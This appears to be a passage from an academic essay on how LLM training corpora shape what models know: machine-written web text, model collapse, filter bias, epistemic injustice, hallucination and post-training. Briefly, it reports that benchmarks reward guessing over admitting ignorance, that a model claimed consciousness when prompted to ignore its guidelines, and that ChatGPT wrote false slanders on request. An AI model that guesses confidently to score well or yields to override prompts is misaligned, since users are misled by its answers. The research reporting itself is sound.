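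Passing a check is evidence only about what the check tests, so a program that sorts ten lists correctly may still fail on the eleventh. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, cites a finding that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. Some verifiers are themselves models that score other models' answers, and their scores are closer to a second opinion than to a proof. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used such a model to select synthetic examples for repeated rounds of training. Under policies that kept the amount of data constant, performance improved at first and then declined.

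### How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers estimate the amount of machine-written text by running detectors on samples of web pages. Detectors miss some machine text and flag some human text, so the share they flag needs correcting:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detector's false alarm rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags. Researchers can measure this rate on pages from before ChatGPT. The detection rate, the share of machine-written pages that it catches, is harder to establish because it depends on which model wrote the text and how much a person edited it.

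Three studies from 2026 give the best current figures, all using samples from Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, both counted pages that AI had written or edited. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counted articles that were mainly AI-written.

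| Study | Sample | Estimate | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | 24% of all pages in August 2026 | Main detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text and 36% of non-English, and flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022; the estimate corrects for errors |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT; no correction for misses |
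| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020–2026 | 50% of new articles in early 2026 | Three detectors, each flagging 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missing 0.1% to 2% of test articles |

Estimates for *new* text run from about a third to a half. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* explains that the lower figure covers all kinds of pages, but only the 10% to 15% that carry a publication date. It also reports that Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, found AI text on 35% of newly published websites. Graphite measured its low miss rate on articles that models wrote straight from a summary. It did not test drafts that people had edited, which are probably harder to detect.

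The estimates for *all* pages are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 32.8% for English-only pages, more than three times Pew's 10%. If Pew's detector also caught 72% of machine text, the formula would raise its figure only to about 13%. The two studies used the same open detector but set different thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text. They also used a second detector and corrected for errors by type of page, so their estimate is better for the web as a whole, but the gap between the studies calls for caution.

 

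Machine-written text can make up a growing share of all web pages even if its share of new articles is steady. Graphite found that its share of new articles had been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. If half of new articles are machine-written, each year's additions raise the share across the whole web towards half, because most older pages were written by people.

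Machine text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was most common on sites that few other sites link to, such as small-business sites. A page about the bridge in Veldansk would probably be on a site like that.

None of these studies measured how many claims lack a witness. A curator's own account of an excavation counts as AI-edited if a chatbot tidied the prose, and so does a wholly invented history. Developers also filter web pages before training, so a training corpus may contain a different share of such text than the web does.

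### Model collapse in the simplest case

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. A normal distribution, or bell curve, can show how this happens. We draw *n* numbers from the curve, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and use these to define a new bell curve. We then repeat the process with the new curve.

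The fitted mean is the centre of the sample itself, so the numbers lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. On average this reduces the variance from σ² to σ² − σ²/n. After *t* rounds,

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, one round removes only 1%, but 100 rounds leave about 37% of the original variance.

Statisticians can correct for the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. This keeps the *expected* variance constant but does not prevent collapse. A few runs become very wide and keep the average up, while the typical run narrows to about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts away from its starting point.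 *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical run is what matters, because developers train one sequence of models and never see the average of many.

Text loses rare items in a similar way. If one page in 10,000 mentions Veldansk, a new sample of 10,000 pages will leave the town out more than a third of the time, and copies made only from that sample cannot restore it.

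Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. Their output contained more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange passages that the first model would never have produced. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

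### Keeping the original text

It is unrealistic to assume that all the old text gets replaced, since the web keeps many of its old pages. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive small language models from scratch, either replacing the earlier data with each model's output or adding the output to it. The error on test text rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

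They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, *c*, so the total after *t* rounds is *c × t*. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round *i* is only 1/*i* of the corpus and adds *c*/*i*². The total is then

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65c

however many rounds there are. The original data still help, even though their share of the corpus shrinks towards zero. Accumulation did not work perfectly everywhere. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

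Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some refer to growing error, others to the loss of variety or rare cases, and one to a change in how much additional data helps. In one earlier experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

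Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so he is partly assessing his own side's evidence, but the conclusion fits both sides' results. In Le's version of the OPT-125m experiment, models trained only on earlier output kept 59% of their rare words after ten generations, while those given 30% fresh human text in each round kept 81%.

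### Variety without witnesses

Model collapse and the lack of an original witness are different problems, as the accumulation study shows. Its original corpus, TinyStories, consists of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Nobody witnessed the events in them, but the models trained on the accumulated stories did not collapse.

The same can happen with claims presented as fact. Suppose the real founding dates of 1,000 towns follow a bell curve centred on 1650, with a standard deviation of 100 years. A model gives each town a new date drawn at random from that curve. The new dates have almost the same mean and variance as the real ones, so a test for lost variety would not detect the errors, but only about three towns would get the right date by chance.

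Conversely, a corpus can collapse even when its remaining claims all come from witnesses. If repeated copying removes 800 of the towns but preserves the archivists' dates for the other 200, each remaining date still comes from an archivist who knew it.

One of the eight definitions, the appearance of output that the original data do not support, comes closer to describing text with no original witness. But it covers only output outside the range of the original data, and an invented date can fall within that range.

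The remedies differ too. Keeping all the old text protects the archivist's article, but it also keeps the invented date for the bridge. Filtering for plausible text can make matters worse. When Le kept the half of the output to which OPT-125m assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% in a random half. Such a filter could remove a true report of something unusual and keep the invented date, 1794, because it is a plausible year for a bridge.

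### Counterfeit agreement

Suppose that 40 travel writers ask the same chatbot about the bridge. If it always outputs its most probable answer, all 40 of their websites will give the year as 1794. The chatbot would have given every writer the same year whether or not it was true, so by Goldman's reasoning about dependent opinions, the other 39 pages add no evidence to the first. The pages still look like independent reports because they have different authors and wording, and software that removes near-copies may keep them all.

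A later model is likely to count the 40 pages anyway. If two pages give the archivist's date of 1788 and the passages are otherwise similar, a model that matches frequencies will give the true year a probability of less than 5%. It may then repeat 1794 to more writers. A chatbot that searches the web could cite several of the 40 pages, and a careful user who opened them would find that they agreed.

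The websites would agree less if the chatbot chose its answers at random according to their probabilities. They might give 1780, 1794 and 1811, and the disagreement would suggest that nobody had looked the date up. Settings that make a chatbot's answers more consistent can therefore hide that it is guessing.

### Who goes on finding things out

Fresh reports from people help with both problems, but people may stop producing them if they can ask a model instead. Le describes this with a simple model in which a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out for oneself costs *c*. People who investigate gain 1 − *c*, while people who ask the model gain its accuracy, *a*. If *a* is higher, more people ask, fewer fresh reports enter the corpus, and accuracy falls until

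a = 1 − c

If finding out costs 0.3, the model settles at 70% accuracy, and people are on average no better off than without it. This assumes everyone faces the same cost. When costs differ, the people with the highest costs still gain.

Checking can improve the result. If people can check the language model's answer with an effort of 0.05 and investigate only when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%, and what the checkers write is correct. Le tested this only in simulations. In his model, checking is no longer worthwhile once the effort reaches *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 here. Proofs and programs are often easy to check. But to check the date of the bridge in Veldansk, a user with no record of its source would have to search the archives, just as she would to find the date herself.

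## Whose testimony the corpus contains

Some people's testimony is much more likely than others' to reach a training corpus. A retired mason in Veldansk may know exactly when the bridge was built, because his family's firm built it and he still has the accounts. If he never puts them online, no model can learn the date from him. If he writes a page about them, a crawler has to find it, and the page has to pass filters for language and quality before it enters the corpus.

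### Who writes and what crawlers collect

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed research on who wrote the texts that developers of early models valued most. Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors, few of them live in rural areas, and a small number write most of the content. OpenAI chose training text for GPT-2 from websites that popular Reddit posts linked to, and 71% of Reddit's users were male in 2016. In an open copy of that training text, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

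Most web text now reaches developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has collected pages since 2008. The archive supplied text for T5, GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon, among other models, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column shows the share of pages divided by the share of speakers.

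| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

For its number of speakers, German has about 20 times as many pages as Arabic.

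A document's language is a poor guide to where it comes from, since people write English in Lagos as well as in London. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to identify regions from the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in two large open corpora. An address ending in ".fr", for example, suggests France. They could assign a region to only 26% of the documents, and an address does not show where the writer lives. The table gives their counts for five regions that had seemed poorly covered in their smaller sample of the English text.

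| Region | English documents | Documents in the region's other main languages | Those languages' share of the region's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719 million | 0.3 million | Under 1% |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million | 5% |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million | 5% |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million | 60% |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million | 76% |

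The gap is much wider at the extremes. The corpora contain 1.33 billion English documents with British addresses and 546 documents with Malawian addresses in Chichewa, a main language of Malawi.

A fair number of documents may still come from very few witnesses. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region that had enough text to study. In 34% of them, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied all the documents, typically a multilingual portal or a site that publishes machine translations in bulk.

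For many smaller languages, the main source of text is the Bible. *FineWeb2* reports that in 70% of its 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model can learn a language's grammar from a translated Gospel, but the text contains nothing that today's speakers have seen or found out for themselves.

### What the filters keep

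The first filter usually checks the language. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten language and quality filters on 10.3 million English-language websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but full of local names that the filter mistook for foreign words. A country's wealth made no significant difference to how often its pages were removed.

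Quality filters often select text that resembles a chosen set of sources. The filter for GPT-3 was a classifier trained to distinguish a random sample of the web from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022 and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools that were larger, or in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score. But combined, by the study's coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where house prices were four times as high and the share of college graduates was 50 points higher would score about 12 points higher than a school in a wholly rural county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between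 schools.

The filter's scores were largely unrelated to reliability. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as unreliable scored as well as those from reliable ones. Opinion pieces in the school papers scored five points lower if they used "I", "we" or "you", other things being equal. This puts witnesses at a disadvantage, because they often have to write "I saw" or "we measured".

In a later audit, Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all filters favoured individuals over organizations, even on the same topic. They had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors. A version of the GPT-3 filter ranked 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth of all pages, and 33% of those from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. Home inspectors examine buildings for a living, though many of their pages are probably advertisements. Across several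 filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. An automatic classifier found it in 0.18% of the documents in the least filtered corpus and 0.0009% of those in a corpus filtered for educational content. In C4, a corpus Google built, a banned-word filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had labelled as African American Language. The classifier's shares may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half of the labelled texts. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

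The effects also depend on the kind of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that one list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. A filter that selects pages similar to those linked from Reddit removed 33% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 45% of those that mentioned Western men. Before any filtering, only about 21% of the mentions were of women. These figures cover people in a public database who were written about, not the people who wrote the text. The same study surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones disclose less about their filters, so outsiders cannot repeat these audits on most commercial models.

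Repetition then gives some of the surviving writers more influence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half of the documents in popular training mixtures have at least one duplicate. A news agency's story may appear on hundreds of sites, while the mason's page about his accounts probably appears on one.

### Too little credit and too few concepts

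The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. (She is not the Elizabeth Fricker whose views on testimony came up earlier.) She distinguishes two kinds:

- **Testimonial injustice**: a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against the speaker's identity.
- **Hermeneutical injustice**: people cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot get others to understand it, because the shared stock of concepts has a gap where their group's experience should be.

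*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling tap water until researchers found high levels of lead. Its example of hermeneutical injustice is a transgender person in a society with no widely understood concepts for variation in gender.

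Kay and colleagues argue that AI systems can commit both kinds. A model can learn a slander from its corpus and repeat it to a large audience. In tests in early 2023, ChatGPT wrote false stories on request for 80 of 100 prompts when it ran on GPT-3.5, and for all 100 on GPT-4. One story claimed that parents bereaved by a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. Because the testers had asked for falsehoods, the result shows that the model could produce the slander, but not that it discredited the parents when asked what happened. Kay and colleagues point out that the harm also requires people to trust the machine too much.

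Their other examples concern concepts and access. The image generator Midjourney drew Native Americans and Japanese warriors in group selfies, all with the broad grin of a modern American snapshot. GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes depending on the language of the question. For strikes against Kurdish fighters, its average figures were lower in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. These systems are old, but the uneven corpora behind such failures remain.

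The concept of hermeneutical injustice applies fairly easily to a corpus because it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. Speakers of Chichewa may have good words for their experience of a clinic or a drought, but a model that has learned little from them will tend to describe those experiences in the terms English-speaking visitors use. If most of the documents in a language are Bible translations, the model may learn that language's words for sacrifice and prophecy better than its words for a blood test.

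### Looking for the prejudiced hearer

Testimonial injustice is harder to find in the making of a corpus, because it requires someone to hear testimony and give it too little credit. The quality filter is a poor candidate because it scores the words on a page without representing anything about who wrote them. It doesn't assess credibility either, since its scores don't distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. A low score for the mason's page is therefore not a judgment about whether to believe him.

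The developers who chose the filter have not disbelieved him either, since they never read his page. They may still hold a prejudice about writing in general, which Gururangan and colleagues call a "language ideology", an often unspoken belief that some ways of writing are better than others. A developer who assumed that rural people write nothing worth reading would come close to Miranda Fricker's description. A developer who picked Wikipedia as a model of good text because it was free and convenient would not, even though the resulting corpus might be the same.

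A practice can treat people unfairly even when no one carrying it out is prejudiced. If a court accepts only typed statements in formal English, the rule is unfair to a labourer who is turned away, even if the clerk has no prejudice against him. The rule becomes harder to excuse once the judges know whom it excludes. Auditors showed in 2021 that C4's list of banned words removed an unusually large share of text by and about minorities, so developers who have used such lists since then without checking their effects can't plead ignorance. Miranda Fricker recognizes that power can be structural, embedded in norms and material inequalities without any particular person exercising it. But her account of testimonial injustice still requires prejudice somewhere, and negligence about a known effect is not quite prejudice.

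In most cases, therefore, the wrong is better described as exclusion before anyone listens. Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong, pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice stops people from being asked. Some exclusion from corpora may be of this kind, and some happens long before a crawler collects any text. Kay and colleagues cite Kristie Dotson's idea of testimonial smothering, in which speakers who expect to be dismissed or misunderstood keep their testimony to themselves. If the mason's neighbours in Veldansk are prejudiced hearers who have laughed at his stories for years, he may never write the page.

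A trained model can itself be a hearer when its prompt contains documents, and researchers can test it for prejudice. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer governments and newspapers to individuals. They also varied the sex and age of the supposed individuals, which made little difference, though most models slightly favoured women and older people. All models gave more weight to social media users with more followers, which could disadvantage a little-known witness whatever group she belongs to.

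Dialect may matter more. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes research in which models associated tweets in African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. These associations don't establish that a model gives less weight to what speakers of the dialect report. A direct test would give a model two conflicting reports that otherwise differ only in dialect and see which one it accepts. If it consistently favoured the mainstream dialect, and the writer's dialect was no guide to accuracy, the result would be very close to testimonial injustice. The main doubt would be whether a model can be prejudiced in the way that makes a person blameworthy.

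### What a model loses when witnesses are missing

Excluding people's writing from the corpus can be unfair without making a model less accurate. If the archivist has already published the date of the bridge, the mason's page adds little, but a filter that rejected it for its rural style may still have treated him unfairly. A model can also be less accurate without anyone being wronged, for example if the only person who knew the date chose not to publish it.

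The epistemic complaint is strongest where people in different places would truthfully give different answers. A model asked when the school year starts is likely to answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. Suppose 90% of the pages about this come from countries where school starts in September, and half the users live elsewhere. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong for half its users, although every page it learned from was true. Like the old reports that named a former mayor, the claims have lost a qualification, here the place where they hold.

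Mukherjee and colleagues designed MAPLE, their experiment with news articles labelled by web address, country and continent, around this problem. The models with and without labels trained on the same 41.9 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. The effect was modest: with labels, a model with one billion parameters switched to the right answers when the country changed in 7.8% of question pairs, up from 6.0% without them. The gain was slightly larger in a model three times the size, but both models still failed on most pairs.

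Models trained with only the address predicted news text almost as well as those trained with all three labels, probably because addresses contain country codes and the names of local papers. Developers who strip addresses from a corpus therefore discard useful information about where each claim applies.

When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the model became worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without labels. A label can help a model apply Kenyan testimony to Kenyan questions only if the corpus contains Kenyan testimony.

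The concentration of sources that Al Ghussin and colleagues found is another epistemic problem, because a corpus that relies on one website for a region may contain no other source that could reveal the site's mistakes.

### Permission and fair weight

Developers could collect more text from people whom corpora now leave out, but those people may not want this. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would rather keep their work out of training, because of copyright or because nobody asked them. Gururangan and colleagues did not ask permission either when they collected the school articles, many of them written by minors, so they kept the text private and trained no language model on it. A developer who takes the mason's page without asking does not obviously make up for the years when nobody listened to him. Whether he was wronged by being left out depends partly on whether he wanted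 to be included, which the corpus does not show.

Adding more text can also worsen a corpus's misrepresentation of a group. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes, though their annotators often disagreed about individual texts. Some texts that resembled African American Language came from companies' social media accounts. Scraping more text like this would add little testimony from the people who speak it.

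Weighting each language in proportion to its speakers would not necessarily be fair. By the figures for Common Crawl, each Arabic page would have to count about 13 times as much as each English one. That would give Arabic speakers more influence over the model, but it would add no new Arabic-speaking witnesses, and a mistake on an Arabic hotel's website would count 13 times as much as the same mistake on an English one.

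Miranda Fricker objects to withholding credit because of prejudice, which still allows giving some sources less credit for good reasons. The mason's accounts deserve more weight on the date of the bridge than 40 travel pages that repeat a chatbot's guess, but a pharmacologist deserves more weight than the mason on the right dose of a drug. A filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia does not measure how well placed a writer is to know the subject. People whom corpora neglect are frequently the best placed to know about their own towns, work and illnesses, so treating them fairly often improves accuracy too.

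People who know a language can better judge which websites are good sources of text in it. The developers of BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, held events where communities of language researchers helped choose the websites to crawl. Someone who reads Chichewa can tell a local newspaper from a site full of machine translations, but she cannot give permission on behalf of the journalists whose articles the crawler collects.

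## What a model's statement inherits from the corpus

Even if a corpus includes the people best placed to know about a subject, a model's statement about it may owe nothing to them. Suppose that a chatbot makes four statements in one conversation:

- Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703.
- Saint Petersburg is 28 years older than Veldansk.
- The mason who built the bridge in Veldansk was born on 4 March.
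- The chatbot is an AI and has no feelings.

A model can sound equally confident when it gives the date 1703, says which of two towns is older, states a mason's birthday, and makes a remark about feelings, but the corpus does not support these statements equally. Thousands of pages give the date. Perhaps no page compares the ages of the two towns, but the corpus contains a founding date for each. No page gives the mason's birthday, and the remark about feelings comes from post-training.

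### Repeating claims and combining them

Somebody recorded the date Saint Petersburg was founded, historians compared the records, and editors corrected misprints. A model that repeats the date passes on the result of their work. This is the best case. Even here, counting the pages that give the date overstates the support for it if many were copied from one another.

No source states the comparison of ages. A user who believes it relies on the two dates and on the model's subtraction. If 1703 is 99% likely to be right and Veldansk's date, 1731, is 80% likely, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 79%. The risk of error grows with the number of claims a conclusion needs. If it needs ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

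Combining sources can also produce an error that none of them contains. One page may correctly give 1712 as the year Saint Petersburg became the capital, and another may correctly give 1731 as the year Veldansk was founded. If a model mistakes 1712 for Saint Petersburg's founding date, it will wrongly conclude that the city is 19 years older than Veldansk.

When sources conflict, somebody has to weigh them. Reynolds gives the example of an inspector who judges by eye that a platform is level, while a calibrated instrument measures too steep a slope and technicians report that the instrument works. Which of the three to believe depends on how reliable each one is and how well they have corrected one another in the past. A model can attempt such weighing when it reasons about documents in its prompt, but not when it answers directly from its weights.

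### Details that nobody attested

The mason's birthday is invented, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains mathematically why models invent such things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Ordinary pretraining provably leads to factual errors even if every statement in the corpus is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's.

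Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The share that appears only once, here 20%, is called the singleton rate. Alan Turing realized that this rate estimates how much of what you read next will be new. In this case, about 20% of the next birthdays you read will belong to people whose birthdays you haven't seen. A base model learns to state birthdays about as often as its corpus does, and when it states one for someone whose birthday it has never seen, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

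With *s* for the singleton rate and *N* for the number of statements, the result for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. In the example, the second and third terms come to about 0.02, so if δ is zero, at least 18% of the model's answers will be wrong.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares how often statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability appear in the model's own output and in real text. If these frequencies differed much, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes how avoiding errors can conflict with calibration, since perfect calibration on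 rare facts could force a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, which may be false.

Birthdays that appear only once in the corpus matter to this result because they indicate how many others the corpus leaves out. The result does not imply that models invent the facts they have seen once. Someone attested to a birthday that appears in only one obituary, and a model may recall it correctly.

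The result also doesn't explain every invention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references to books and articles, since these usually appear more than once in the training text. Models have invented them anyway. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

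Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. A model with a one in 365 chance of guessing a birthday therefore scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

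Like the invented date of the bridge, the birthday has no testimonial support, even if it is right. But it inherits its form from the corpus, where biographies usually give a day and a month, so it looks like something a biographer found out.

### What post-training adds to the model's answers

Šekrst traced language models' denials of consciousness by counting phrases in two pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

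| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2 learned its denials mostly from example dialogues, not from web pages about chatbots, which Šekrst had expected to be the source. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of only about 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues raised this to 25%.

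The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when prompted to ignore its guidelines. The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters, and larger models may answer more consistently.

Even a consistent answer would not be evidence. Šekrst requires that the state a report describes help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, however sincere the speaker was. The people who wrote the example dialogues and ranked the answers had no access to any inner states of the model, so those states could not have influenced their choices. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious, and leaves open whether models have inner lives.

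Other statements from post-training come from better sources. A developer knows the model's name and which company built it. If the developer includes these facts in the example dialogues, the model's answer passes on testimony from someone in a position to know. The reliability of a statement instilled in post-training therefore depends on what grounds the people who chose it had for believing it.

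### Old corrections and new errors

On Reynolds's theory, an output is *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws it. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated laboratory instrument whose errors would show up in later checks. It is only weakly answerable, even if true, when a text-only model produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports.

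A model can inherit answerability from past corrections. Suppose an encyclopedia gave 1712 as the founding date of Saint Petersburg, a historian complained, and the editors changed it to 1703. Later writers copied the corrected date, and a model learned it from their texts in training. The historian's correction still affects what the model states. Reynolds calls this *derivative* answerability, and it depends on training preserving the effects of such corrections.

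Answerability is *live* only if a new mismatch can affect the output now. If an archivist proved next year that work on the fortress began in 1702, the discovery would not affect a model whose training had ended, unless it reached the model through a search or a user.

Even then, the model may not correct its answer. Reynolds lists five things that a system needs to detect and repair a new error. Information about the relevant facts must reach it, and it must be able to register the mismatch. The check must not simply repeat the original error. The mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the system must make the change in time to matter. A thermometer with an independent monitor that correctly warns of a fault meets the first four conditions, but fails the fifth if everybody ignores the warnings.

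A chatbot can meet all five conditions for one conversation. When a user shows it the archivist's article, it changes its answer to 1702. Its weights stay the same, so the next user gets 1703 again. Web search can correct the answer for longer, but an out-of-date index may return a page from before the discovery.

Of the chatbot's four statements, the founding date has the most derivative answerability. The comparison of ages inherits some from each of the two dates, and a model that writes out its reasoning can also check the subtraction. The mason's birthday has none, because nobody checked any version of it against the facts. The denial of feelings is answerable mainly to what developers and raters approved of.

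Reynolds also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a subject better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. This prediction fits the invented references. The loss of such details is a serious gap, because readers use them to check what a writer says. Reynolds proposes experiments to test the theory on real systems but has not yet run them.

### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

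Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution from a textbook without believing it. If the pupils gain knowledge from this teacher, then the fact that a model may lack beliefs doesn't prevent its users from learning the date 1703 from it.

Using the case this way goes further than Lackey does. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) lists her among philosophers who conclude that machines cannot be testifiers. But her requirement that the speaker be reliable can apply to a model even if nobody calls its output testimony.

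In Reynolds's terms, the lesson has derivative answerability. Biologists corrected their claims against fossils, and the textbook preserved the results. The teacher can also reopen the textbook, notice that she has misquoted it and correct herself the next day. If the next edition changes a date, her lesson will change too.

Suppose the teacher loses these abilities. She no longer has the textbook, so she teaches from memory, and she can't learn about anything biologists have discovered since. It still seems that her pupils can learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, provided she remembers it accurately. So a speaker can pass on old knowledge without being able to detect new errors, though she needs that ability to remain reliable when the science changes or the book was wrong.

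A more important difference between a model and the teacher is that the model fills gaps in its memory with whatever texts usually say, in the same tone as everything else. Suppose the teacher did this too. In a lesson of 100 statements, she takes 90 from the textbook, which are right 99% of the time, and improvises ten, which are right 30% of the time. About 92% of the lesson is true, but this figure is too low for the 90 statements and far too high for the other ten.

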